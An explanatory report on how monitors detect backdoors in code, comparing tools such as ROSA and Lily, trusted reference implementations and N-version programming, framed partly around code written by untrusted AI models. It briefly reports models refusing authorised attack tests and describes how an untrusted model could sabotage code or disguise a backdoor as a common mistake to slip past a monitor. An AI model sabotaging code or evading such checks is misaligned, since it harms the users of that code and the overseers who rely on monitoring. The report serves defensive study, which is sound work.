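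At least four of the planted flaws were backdoors by Zhang and colleagues' description, and the entrants triggered at least three of them. One was in curl, where the fuzzer had failed. But three of the four contained a telltale "flag" string of the kind used in hacking puzzles, so these results are weak evidence about disguised backdoors. The fourth, in a Java library for Office documents, had deliberately obscure code. Entrants triggered it, but nobody produced a valid repair.

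#### Finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. It contains 117 serious smart contract flaws from 40 security audits. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In the first mode, the agent reviews the code and earns credit for each known flaw it reports. In the second, it must repair the contract. In the third, it attacks a contract on an isolated test blockchain and succeeds if it takes the money.

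GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploitation, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at detection, partly because they sometimes stopped after finding one flaw. OpenAI suggests that exploitation is easier for agents because the goal is explicit. An agent can keep going until it has taken all the money, but a reviewer can't tell whether it has found every flaw. This is a good reason to give a model a concrete task, such as "log in without the password", instead of asking it whether the code looks safe.

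Some of EVMbench's labels appear to be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset and found four supposedly serious flaws that nobody can exploit. In one, a trader could supposedly cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract erases the order's owner after the first cancellation, so the second attempt fails. Another supposed attack relied on a number wrapping around when it fell below zero, but in the version of the language the contract uses, this stops the transaction instead.

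These errors matter more for the detection scores, where an agent gains credit for repeating a false claim and loses credit for correctly dismissing one. An exploit scores only if it moves the money, so a false label could only lower the exploitation score. OpenZeppelin's other objection, that most of the audits were public before the tested models finished training, affects both scores because the models may have memorized the answers.

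### Costs, refusals and false proof

Searching for an input is fairly cheap per attempt. Vals AI reports an average of $3.66 and 14 minutes per test for Wonder, while GPT-6 Luna scored within about four points of Wonder for $0.13. DARPA reports an average of about $152 per task in its contest. A successful search in a large program can cost much more. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and models in the final, or roughly $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found. That money also paid for repairs and for finding flaws the organizers hadn't planted, and the teams duplicated much of each other's work.

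The program also has to run, which can take a lot of preparation. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, took about eight minutes to build in the contest and produced 47 test programs of 455 megabytes each, enough to use up some entrants' disk space or memory. For websites, the difficulty may be logging in. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting agent that at one point used 80% of its tokens to get past login pages. Its developers then set aside a physical computer to keep it logged in.

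A successful test sets off the payload, so the sandbox has to contain whatever the payload does, such as deleting a home directory. The sandbox also has to contain the testing agent, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. Vals AI reran its whole benchmark with the agents' sandboxes cut off from the internet. However, isolation may keep a backdoor from triggering if it waits for a particular server or date that the sandbox lacks. For similar reasons, EVMbench leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing.

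Some models refuse to write attacks even in an authorized test, and Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. This may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% on CyberBench while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% in one entry and 75% in another marked "CVP", presumably because the second had looser safeguards. A defender may need special permission from the developer before a capable model will help.

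A more awkward problem is an input that seems to prove a backdoor but doesn't. The developers of the bug-hunting agent found that about 80% of its raw findings were false. They added a second agent solely to disprove the findings, but PentesterLab reports that the false share fell only to about 60%. Even a real crash can mislead. GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a crash when testing the compression library zlib, but concluded that it required the library to be in a state unlikely to arise in practice.

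The same can happen with sudo. By default, sudo doesn't ask for a password again for a few minutes after a correct one. An agent that had just logged in properly could try a wrong password, see the command run as root and report a backdoor. To rule this out, the tester should start from a fresh copy of the system and check that the secret password works and a different wrong password doesn't.

In other cases the input triggers a real flaw, but not the one in question. Desai and colleagues found that 32 of PAGENT's inputs also crashed the repaired version of the program, so either the repair was incomplete or the inputs triggered a different flaw. A monitor checking a suspected new backdoor can't run this test because it has no repaired version.

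## What does comparing a program with itself or its earlier version reveal?

A monitor checking a new change usually has the version of the program from before the change, though it has no repaired version. If some input makes the new version start a shell and the old version doesn't, a reviewer has good reason to ask why. Without an old version, a monitor can still compare the program with itself across similar inputs. For example, sudo should react to every wrong password in much the same way.

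Comparing a program with itself or with its earlier version can partly replace the written rule that most programs lack. Kokkonis and colleagues have built a tool for each comparison. ROSA compares a program's reactions to similar inputs, and Lily compares a new version with the previous one. Neither tool uses a language model, and people rather than AI models planted all the backdoors in the tests.

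### How a fuzzer explores a program

ROSA and Lily both use AFL++, a free fuzzer, to search for triggers. AFL++ starts from a few sample inputs, or seeds, such as an ordinary web request, and mutates them to make new inputs. It records each jump the program makes between blocks of code, and keeps a mutated input as a new seed if it causes a jump that no earlier input caused. This method is called coverage-guided fuzzing, where coverage means the share of the code that the inputs have run.

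A software library can't run on its own, so its developers write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's data to the library. The harness for the image library libpng, for example, loads each input as a PNG file. The fuzzer can't test functions that it can't reach through the harness.

Fuzzers normally report only crashes and memory errors, and a well-made backdoor, like the hidden password in sudo, causes neither.

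On March 28, 2021, somebody added an eleven-line backdoor to the source code of the programming language PHP, under the name of its founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and with the message "Fix typo". The new lines, described in PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021), looked for a web header called "User-Agentt", with an extra "t". If the header contained the word "zerodium", PHP skipped the first eight characters and ran the rest as code. A maintainer, Nikita Popov, soon removed the lines. The attacker put them back hours later under Popov's name, and a second maintainer removed them again. According to the timestamps in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021), the episode lasted about 14 hours.

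A fuzzer could eventually have produced that header. It would have saved the request for reaching new code but reported nothing, because PHP would have run the attacker's text and continued normally.

### Why system calls give a payload away

A program can do arithmetic by itself, but it has to ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. These requests are called system calls. On Linux, `read` and `write` transfer data, `open` opens a file, `clone` creates a new process and `execve` runs a program. A tracing tool such as strace can list the calls a program makes while it runs.

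When sudo receives a wrong password, it makes the calls needed to print an error message, instead of the ones it makes for the right password, which create a process and run the command. The hidden password `let_me_in` isn't the user's password, yet it produces the calls that run the command. A monitor can detect this without the correct password, as long as it tries only wrong ones and checks that they all have similar effects. Testers call the rule that these effects should be similar a metamorphic oracle. It defines how two runs should relate, so nobody has to specify the right result for either.

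Most payloads need system calls because they do something outside the program, such as opening a shell or deleting a directory. All 17 backdoors that Kokkonis and colleagues collected changed the set of system calls the program made when triggered, although some used only common ones. Comparing system calls can miss a payload that changes only a result.

### How ROSA decides which inputs should behave alike

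Sudo should clearly treat all wrong passwords the same way, but it also accepts many options, users and commands, and listing every group of inputs that should behave alike would take far too long. ROSA instead estimates the groups from the paths that inputs take through the code, assuming that similar paths should have similar effects.

In the first phase, ROSA runs the fuzzer for about one minute. It stores the inputs that make the program take different combinations of jumps, along with the types of system call each input causes. The fuzzer is unlikely to find a secret trigger in that time, so ROSA treats what it has stored as normal behaviour.

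The second phase lasts for hours. For each new input, ROSA finds the stored input whose path was most similar and compares the system calls of the two. It measures similarity by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary program with four possible jumps and three types of system call. In the table, 1 means the input caused the jump or call and 0 means it did not.

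| Input | Jumps 1 to 4 | Distance from new input | `read`, `kill`, `open` | Distance from new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1111 | | 101 | |
| Stored input A | 1010 | 2 | 001 | 1 |
| Stored input B | 0100 | 3 | Not compared | |

Input A differs from the new input at two jumps and input B at three, so ROSA chooses A. It then compares the system calls of A and the new input. Only the new input caused a `read`, so the distance is 1, and ROSA reports the new input because the distance is above zero. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its calls differed from those of both.

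The same steps expose a real backdoor in the web server of a Belkin router. Of the four system calls tracked in Kokkonis and colleagues' demonstration, ordinary requests cause only `read` and `write`. A request for a nonexistent page, `/abcd`, also causes only those two, and ROSA passes it as safe. A request for `/dev.cgi?c=foo` causes `clone` and `execve` as well, which the most similar stored request did not. A person who traces those two extra calls sees the server start a shell and run a command for someone who never logged in.

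If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some normal behaviour and later reports it as suspicious. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor during this phase, and ROSA will store the result as normal. The exact length did not matter much. With lengths between 30 seconds and 20 minutes, at least 72% of runs succeeded. At one minute, the fuzzer triggered the backdoor too early in ten of 180 runs, but this never prevented ROSA from finding it, because other inputs that triggered the same backdoor still stood out.

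### ROSA's results on 17 backdoors

Earlier researchers had each tested their tools on their own small collections of backdoors, some of which no longer exist. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore built Rosarum, a public set of 17 backdoored programs. Seven of the backdoors are real. Four of these come from routers and the other three from PHP and the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten backdoors are artificial. One is the sudo password, and a researcher outside the ROSA project planted the other nine in widely used open-source programs. ROSA's developers searched for those nine without knowing how they worked. Rosarum leaves out the XZ Utils backdoor because no fuzzer could pass its signature check in a reasonable time.

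ROSA ran ten times on each backdoor, for up to eight hours per run. The Belkin backdoor needed a second set of ten runs because the fuzzer never triggered it with the standard sample requests. With samples that contained only a web address, ROSA found it in seven of the ten. Overall, ROSA succeeded in 156 of 180 runs, or 87%, but it needed that one hint about where to look to find all 17 backdoors. Without the extra runs, it found 16 and succeeded in 88% of runs.

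All 24 failures happened because AFL++ never produced the trigger. Whenever it did, ROSA flagged the behaviour as suspicious. This suggests that better inputs would help more than a better comparison. A language model can often work out an input that reaches a suspicious branch, but it then needs a way to tell that the result is wrong. ROSA's comparison might provide one, though Kokkonis and colleagues did not test this combination.

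ROSA had little difficulty finding login bypasses, which most of the models in BinaryAudit missed. Besides sudo's hidden password, it found a bypass in a D-Link router in every run. A tampered login check has to change what the program does in order to let somebody in, even though the code may look ordinary to a reader. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the programs differ and ROSA had up to eight hours for each.

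#### Time and manual checking

ROSA took about 90 minutes on average to find a backdoor. The average ranged from a minute and a half for the Linksys router to five hours for the sound library libsndfile. A person then had to check about seven suspicious inputs, which takes around 15 minutes. The worst case was the database program SQLite, with up to 31 inputs to check in one run. Even 31 is a small fraction of the thousands of inputs the fuzzer typically saved for a program.

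Checking an input that ROSA reports can be quick. The tampered version of ProFTPD was the official download from November 28 to December 2, 2010, according to NVD's *CVE-2010-20103 Detail*, a US government record. When Kokkonis and colleagues traced one of the inputs ROSA reported for it, the server switched to the root user and then started a shell. The input also contained the odd command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ`. A reviewer who knows nothing about ProFTPD's code would probably find this convincing evidence of a backdoor. However, ROSA found this backdoor in only six of ten runs.

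These tests didn't measure how often ROSA flags clean programs, because every program contained a backdoor. ROSA normally produces several false reports per run, so it would probably flag most clean programs at least once. That is acceptable when a company is examining a router before buying thousands and has an expert available. ROSA also needs no source code, which matters because many manufacturers publish only machine code.

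#### The comparison with Stringer

Stringer, an older tool that lists suspicious fixed strings, was the only competitor that Kokkonis and colleagues could still get to work. It found four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check, about 44 times as many items as ROSA. Each string also takes more work to check, because the reviewer has to find it in the machine code and determine its purpose.

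Stringer is still useful because ROSA missed each of the four backdoors Stringer found in at least one run. In libsndfile, Stringer took five seconds and left eight strings to review, while ROSA took about five hours and missed the backdoor in three of ten runs. In libpng, Stringer took four seconds and left nine strings. A reviewer could sensibly run Stringer first and read its list only if it is short.

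### What Lily counts as suspicious

Programmers record their work as commits, each containing one set of changes, and later bundle many commits into a release. Projects often test every commit automatically, which is called continuous integration. Marcozzi and Kokkonis acknowledge in *Bringing automatic detection of backdoors to the CI pipeline* that ROSA doesn't fit this well, because it is slow and raises false alarms. A false alarm in these tests can hold up everyone's work. Kokkonis and colleagues designed Lily, the tool described in *Not In My Git Yard*, to work within the ten minutes that projects typically allow for fuzzing.

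Lily keeps the inputs that the fuzzer saved while testing earlier versions. When a new version arrives, Lily runs it on those inputs and records which types of system call occur together in each run. Lily treats these combinations, called system call profiles, as the new version's usual behaviour. The fuzzer then explores the new version for ten minutes. Lily reports an input only if its profile matches none of the usual ones and differs from the old version's profile on the same input.

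Two invented examples show why Lily needs both conditions. Suppose an update makes a file server record every login in a log file. Many inputs now cause calls that the old version never made, so a tool that looked only for new behaviour would raise an alarm. Lily doesn't, because the saved inputs also cause those calls, which makes them normal for the new version. Suppose instead that the server has always started a compression program when a user requests a whole folder, but none of the saved inputs includes such a request. The behaviour looks unusual, but the old version does the same thing, so Lily again raises no alarm. A hidden shell added by an update meets both conditions, because the old version doesn't start it and neither do the saved inputs.

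#### False alarms on clean changes

Kokkonis and colleagues ran Lily 20 times on each of 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases. They then did an ablation study, removing one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributed. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a false alarm.

| Lily reports behaviour that is | Clean commits | Clean releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
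| New compared with the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Looking only for new behaviour works especially badly on releases, because they contain so many changes. For one part of PHP, this check flagged a clean release in all 80 runs, while the full rule flagged it in none. Looking only for unusual behaviour flagged more than half of the runs on ProFTPD's commits, while the full rule flagged one run in 720. Requiring both conditions may also hide some real backdoors, and cannot reveal more. The number hidden is unknown, because the ablation study used only clean changes.

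Of the 17 false alarms on commits, twelve came from four PHP commits that merged large amounts of work from elsewhere, and three came from a commit that reorganized how the programming language Lua manages memory. One came from a change to libpng's harness, and the last came from ProFTPD, which sometimes made different calls for no apparent reason. A maintainer who knew that a commit was a large merge could expect some false alarms.

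The release alarms were much more concentrated, with 40 of the 43 coming from two updates of libsndfile that Lily flagged in every run. Repeating the test would not clear alarms like these, so somebody would have to examine the code. Across the other releases, the false alarm rate was about 0.3%.

PHP has had nearly 5,000 commits a year since 2011, so the average false-alarm rate of 0.2% would mean about nine false alarms a year. In the test, however, PHP's web server had false alarms in 1.7% of runs, which would mean about 80 a year. That is probably an overestimate, because half of the tested commits were chosen to include changes that the fuzzer could reach. The extra work seems tolerable if each alarm takes only a few minutes to examine.

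### From 1,407 changed lines to seven

The vsFTPd backdoor shows how much code a reviewer may have to read after a comparison raises an alarm. Copies of version 2.3.4 downloaded between June 30 and July 3, 2011 contained code that opened a shell on network port 6200, according to Debian's *CVE-2011-2523*. The trigger was a username containing ":)". Chris Evans, the program's author, noted that the attacker had not tried to obscure the code, as Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* reported at the time. Even so, the tampered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, which a reviewer would have had to read to notice the backdoor.

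When Lily tests the tampered release, AFL++ eventually tries a username containing ":)". This input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, so AFL++ saves it and Lily examines the system calls the server makes in response. The server opens a network connection point, waits for someone to connect and starts a shell. No other saved input makes the tampered release produce that combination of calls. Lily then gives the same username to the previous release, which doesn't produce it either. The behaviour is unusual and new, so Lily reports a backdoor.

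Lily then takes the changed lines that ran on this input and shows those responsible for the unusual calls. For vsFTPd, this leaves seven lines in one file. In them, the server connects anyone who reaches port 6200 to a shell, which a reviewer can understand without reading the rest of the release.

The method also works on much larger changes. Kokkonis and colleagues planted backdoors in releases of 13 programs. The average amount of changed code ranged from about 1,600 lines for vsFTPd to more than two million for PHP. Lily's reports averaged one to 12 lines, depending on the program, and always included code that revealed the backdoor.

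Each report also includes a witness input, the input that triggered the behaviour, which a reviewer who doubts the alarm can run. This addresses both ways that reading the code can fail. The reviewer doesn't have to notice seven lines among 1,407, and any innocent explanation of those lines must also explain why a shell opened.

### How often Lily catches a backdoor

Kokkonis and colleagues measured recall on the 13 open-source backdoors in Rosarum. They left out the four routers, whose makers don't publish a development history. They planted each backdoor in one commit and in three or four releases, then ran Lily 20 times on each change, for ten minutes per run.

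Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs on commits, or 90%, and in 828 of 1,000 runs on releases, or 83%. It caught every backdoor at least once, but a project that tests each change only once should expect the average rates. Giving the fuzzer up to an hour improved detection only slightly.

Most of Lily's misses on releases were in three programs: ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile. It caught their backdoors in only about 40% of runs, because the older versions came with early, less capable harnesses. Its recall for the other ten programs was 96%. The same three backdoors were easier to catch in commits, where the harnesses were more mature.

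The PHP attack is a useful test because the attacker inserted the backdoor, the maintainer removed it, and the attacker inserted it again. When Kokkonis and colleagues replayed those commits, Lily detected each insertion in 80% of runs and raised no alarm at the removal. It might therefore have stopped the attack before a person had to notice it. Popov spotted the backdoor quickly anyway, so Lily would have helped more with vsFTPd and ProFTPD, whose tampered releases went out to users for days.

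An earlier system looked for unusual behaviour by contributors rather than by the program. It caught 15 of 19 attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 11%. Most of those attacks were on projects that Lily wasn't tested on, so the results don't prove that Lily is better. The two systems could also be used together, since a commit from a stranger and a program starting a new shell are separate reasons for suspicion.

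### What both tools can miss

The most serious limit is that the fuzzer never runs much of the code. Kokkonis and colleagues examined 337 code-changing commits in 12 projects and found that the fuzzer reached about 32% of the relevant lines on average, with some commits fully covered and others hardly at all. The 90% detection rate comes from backdoors that the fuzzer could reach. If a backdoor were equally likely to be in any changed line, Lily's recall might be closer to 30%.

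Most of the gap comes from harnesses that give the fuzzer no way into the changed code or were still at an early stage when the commit was made. Kokkonis and colleagues found that with modern harnesses, the fuzzer typically reaches nearly all of the changed code. A project can considerably improve its chances of catching a backdoor by writing better harnesses, and coverage reports show where it needs them. If a commit is poorly covered, finding "nothing suspicious" is very weak evidence that the commit is safe.

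Both tools are also limited because they record only which types of system call occur. Suppose a payroll program reads a list of salaries and writes a list of payments, and a backdoor adds 10% to one employee's pay when a certain note appears in the file. The program makes the same calls with and without the note, so ROSA and Lily would not flag the backdoor, even if the fuzzer found the trigger. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor has to make system calls, because every effect on the outside world depends on them. The payroll backdoor does rely on system calls, but they are the ones the program normally makes.

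This gap matters more if the suspected author is an untrusted model, because such a model might deliberately produce wrong results, which doesn't require a shell. Neither set of experiments included that kind of sabotage. A monitor could compare the actual outputs of the old and new versions, as some older testing tools do. In the payroll example, this would reveal the extra 10% if the tests included the note. However, many honest changes are meant to alter the output, so someone would have to separate the intended differences from the rest.

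Kokkonis and colleagues also conclude that an attacker who knew about Lily could evade it, but that doing so would take considerable effort and risk exposure.

Lily also can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version, because the behaviour isn't new. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest auditing a project once with ROSA and then using Lily to check each change. This seems reasonable for a project that lets an AI model edit existing code, although the evidence comes from backdoors written by people. If a model has just written a whole program, there is no earlier version to compare it with. ROSA can still compare the program with itself, but comparing the program's results with anything else requires somebody to write a second version.

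## What if the trusted version has to be written from scratch?

When a program is completely new, a monitor can ask a trusted model to write a second version, which testers call a reference implementation. The trusted model gets the same task description as the untrusted model but never sees the suspect code. A tool then runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for different results.

Unlike ROSA and Lily, this comparison checks a program's results, so it could catch the payroll backdoor. It still needs a test that contains the trigger, and honest mistakes in either program are a new possible source of false alarms.

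### A discount with a secret customer code

Suppose a shop asks an untrusted model for a function that takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. The model delivers this:

```
price(total, customer):
    if customer is "K7Q4Z":
        return 10% of total
    if total is at least $100:
        return 90% of total, rounding half a cent up
    return total
```

The customer with the discount code `K7Q4Z` pays a tenth of the normal price. The trusted model writes its own function from the shop's request alone, so nothing would lead it to include that code. Its function happens to round half a cent down. A tool generates orders and runs both functions on each one.

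| Order | Customer | Suspect function | Reference | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | B3M8T | $50.00 | $50.00 | They agree |
| $200.00 | B3M8T | $180.00 | $180.00 | They agree |
| $100.05 | B3M8T | $90.05 | $90.04 | The request doesn't mention rounding |
| $200.00 | K7Q4Z | $20.00 | $180.00 | Backdoor |

Without the last order, the only disagreement would be a one-cent difference, and the monitor would probably accept the function. If each customer code is five letters or digits, there are about 60 million possible codes, so a million random ones have only a 1.7% chance of including `K7Q4Z`.

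The tool can do much better if it reads the suspect code, since only the author of the reference has to avoid seeing it. For example, it could copy every fixed string in the suspect function into the tests, which would trigger this backdoor immediately. This wouldn't work if the function contained only a hash of the customer code.

A real order might also include forty products, a delivery address and a voucher. When the two programs give different results for such an order, the tool removes one part at a time and restores any part whose removal makes the results match. This leaves one product and the customer code. Changing the product has no effect on the mismatch, but changing a single character of the code removes it, so the reviewer knows that the code is the trigger.

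Someone then has to check the disagreement against the shop's request. The suspect function may be wrong, or the reference may be. The request may allow both answers, as with the rounding, or it may be an order that neither function was supposed to handle. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of comparison a pseudo-oracle. If a task has one right answer, disagreement means that at least one program is wrong, but agreement only makes it more likely that both are right.

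The comparison should also cover the programs' side effects. A discount function could return the right price while sending the customer list to a stranger, and a tool that compared only prices would miss this. The monitor could also record system calls, as Lily does.

### From testing compilers to exposing a backdoored one

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used this method to test C compilers. They generated random C programs, had several compilers translate each one, and compared what the translated programs printed. They didn't have to work out the right output in advance, which would have been impractical for millions of random programs.

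The tests exposed new compiler bugs every day. Most were in the compilers DIGITAL used for comparison, not in its own. In a search for backdoors, these bugs would cause false alarms, because the error was in the reference rather than the suspect program.

DIGITAL's engineers also had to deal with harmless differences. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two correct compilers can produce different results. The engineers discarded tests that depended on such behaviour. They also printed decimal numbers to only a few digits because they didn't care about rounding errors. The shop could likewise ignore differences of one cent, but an attacker who knew this could steal a cent from every order.

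The tests that exposed differences were typically 500 to 600 lines long. A tool shortened them to a few lines by trying 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. Shortening one test often took 10,000 or more compilations, but computer time was cheaper than an engineer's.

However, random tests can miss rare errors. McKeeman lists the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor as one that the tests could have caught but didn't. That bug affected only a tiny share of divisions, and a well-chosen backdoor trigger comes up even less often in random tests.

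#### Wheeler's second compiler

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a backdoored compiler. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added the code for both tricks to the copy. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong.

In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) thinks that comparing compilers on random programs is extremely unlikely to expose this attack. Wheeler instead developed an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998, inspired by earlier work by McKeeman and colleagues.

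The method first uses a trusted compiler to translate the source code from which the suspect compiler's developers say they built it. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will usually differ because another compiler produced it. This new compiler then translates the same source code. If the suspect compiler is clean, the second result should match it bit for bit. A difference means someone may have tampered with the suspect compiler. Wheeler demonstrated this on a small compiler called tcc, with the widely used GCC as the trusted compiler.

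Wheeler's method compares the finished programs themselves rather than what they do with sample inputs, so nobody has to guess the trigger. This works because compiling the same source code should always give the same machine code. It doesn't work for the discount function, because two authors who write a function separately will produce different code even if both are honest. The monitor can compare only what the functions do, so its test inputs must include the trigger.

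Part of Wheeler's argument does carry over. The trusted compiler can be very slow, and it doesn't have to be perfect or even free of backdoors, as long as it doesn't contain the same triggers as the suspect one. A reference for the discount function could likewise be slow and clumsy, since no customer will use it.

### Having a language model write the reference

Writing a second version used to roughly double the cost of a program, which was a serious obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper.

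Li, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Nuances are the Key*, had ChatGPT read a program, describe what it was meant to do, and write two reference versions from the description. ChatGPT also proposed test inputs. The system ignored an input if the two references gave different outputs. If they gave the same output but the program gave a different one, the system reported a bug.

Li and colleagues tested this on 40 short programs with one bug each and on the corrected versions. The system produced a valid failing test in 75% of its runs on the buggy programs, compared with 29% when they asked ChatGPT to find a bug and write the test. Over ten runs, the system reported a nonexistent bug at least once in two of the 40 correct programs, while ChatGPT alone did so in all 40.

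The system can miss bugs that appear only on certain inputs. One program explores a network of connected points, and its bug appeared only when the network contained a loop. ChatGPT proposed such a network in just three of ten runs, even though nobody had tried to hide the bug. It would be far less likely to guess a secret customer code that triggers a backdoor.

#### Why the trusted model should not see the suspect code

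Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write reference versions from a description, and about 75% of them were free of the original bug. When they instead showed ChatGPT the buggy code and asked for a corrected version, only 7% were free of the bug. ChatGPT usually replied that it had found no bug.

Even a description can pass on an error if a model derives it from the suspect code. One program was supposed to find the longest run of consecutive characters that two texts share. Because of a bug, the code didn't require the characters to be consecutive, and ChatGPT's descriptions often left this requirement out. Only two of the 20 references it wrote from these descriptions were good, compared with all 20 when it received the original description. A monitor should therefore use the description given to the untrusted model, not one that any model derived from the delivered code.

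Tests written from suspect code have the same problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of faults caught fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were generated from faulty code.

However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, found that showing the model the suspect program raised recall from 26% to 29% on a set of difficult C++ programs. It also lowered precision, the share of reported failures that were real, from 76% to 70%. When the program's author is untrusted, a small gain in finding ordinary bugs doesn't seem worth the risk that the model might copy a backdoor, for example by mistaking the line about `K7Q4Z` for a special offer.

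#### More references or better tests

All 517 programs that Liu and colleagues used contained bugs but had passed their existing tests, as a backdoored program normally would. On the C++ programs, they tried a version of Li and colleagues' method with different numbers of references. Going from two references to ten raised precision from 26% to 61% but lowered recall from 21% to 16%. Liu and colleagues' own system did better, with 70% precision and 29% recall.

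Part of the improvement came from better inputs. When Liu and colleagues asked the model for inputs directly, 40% broke the rules of the task. They instead had it write a small program to generate inputs, which made every rule easier to follow. These experiments used GPT-3.5, so the exact rates are badly out of date.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested GPT-3.5 and 15 newer models on 590 short Python tasks. They asked a model for ten programs per task and checked whether their outputs differed. The outputs differed on about two-thirds of the tasks where the model had made mistakes. With only two programs per task, which is closer to comparing one suspect with one reference, the outputs of GPT-4o's programs differed on 33% to 40% of such tasks. Raising the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 helped much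 less than adding programs did.

For backdoors, by contrast, a monitor that must choose between more references and a more thorough search for triggers should probably choose the search in most cases. One reference that charges the normal price is enough to expose `K7Q4Z`, but only if someone tries that code, and having ten references doesn't change that.

Valentin and colleagues describe their method as free of false positives, because two programs that disagree can't both be right. This is true for tasks with one correct answer, but a disagreement shows only that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. A monitor has to identify which program is wrong, and the wrong one may be the reference.

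#### Judging the disagreements

Judging the disagreements can take a lot of work. *DiffSpec* (2024) reports 1,901 tests on which different versions of the same system disagreed, which led to at least four distinct confirmed bugs. The other disagreements weren't necessarily harmless, since many tests can expose the same bug.

AI agents can now do some of this sorting. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) uses a group of agents to examine disagreements between JavaScript engines, the programs that run the code in web pages. The agents run the tests and look up the relevant parts of the language's specification. On past cases, they recognized 84% of the real bugs, with a false positive rate of 18%. That would help sort a long list, but if a program had 100 harmless disagreements with its reference, the agents would still report about 18 of them to a person as bugs.

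JavaScript has a long and precise specification, but a shop's request for a discount function may be only one sentence, which gives a judge much less information.

### When separate authors make the same mistake

Agreement between two programs is good evidence that both are correct only if their authors tend to make different mistakes. For years, engineers who wanted very reliable software assumed that separate teams would. They proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and each answer is decided by a vote among the versions.

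*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Without discussing it with each other, 27 students at two universities wrote the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson checked the answers against a separate version they had tested very heavily.

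Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same test by chance. To calculate how often, let P0 be the chance that no program fails on a given test, which is the product of all their success rates. Let P1 be the chance that exactly one fails. Then:

```
expected shared failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − P0 − P1)
```

Shape of Code gives 127 as the expected number of tests on which two or more of the 1986 programs would fail together. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

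Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But about half of the mistakes Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same ones. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

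#### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the shared failures came from one requirement in the specification, which was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

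Changing the programming language or the coding tool didn't stop programs from failing on the same tests. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs in each pair failed at least one test. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed exactly the same tests. Still, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all those from OpenAI's Codex.

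Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming is useful even when the programs share mistakes.

The averages combine two different effects. One very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Voting removed nearly all of these, because the other two programs in its group usually outvoted it. But voting barely helped with the shared mistake. The groups that failed at all failed about 416 tests on average, and no group failed more than 419, so nearly all the remaining failures seem to come from the same few hundred tests.

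### Backdoors that a reference would share

The first effect is encouraging for backdoor detection. A discount function with a secret customer code is like the one very bad program, because no honest author would include `K7Q4Z` by coincidence. If two trusted references charge that customer the full price, they will outvote the suspect function. This works even if the references aren't fully independent, as long as neither contains the same trigger.

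The second effect is more worrying, because an untrusted model could hide a flaw behind a common mistake. For example, to make the interceptor program ignore certain missiles, it could deliberately use the wrong circle, as many other models do by accident. A trusted model might well make the same mistake, and the two programs would then agree. Even if somebody noticed the flaw later, it would look like an ordinary error in geometry.

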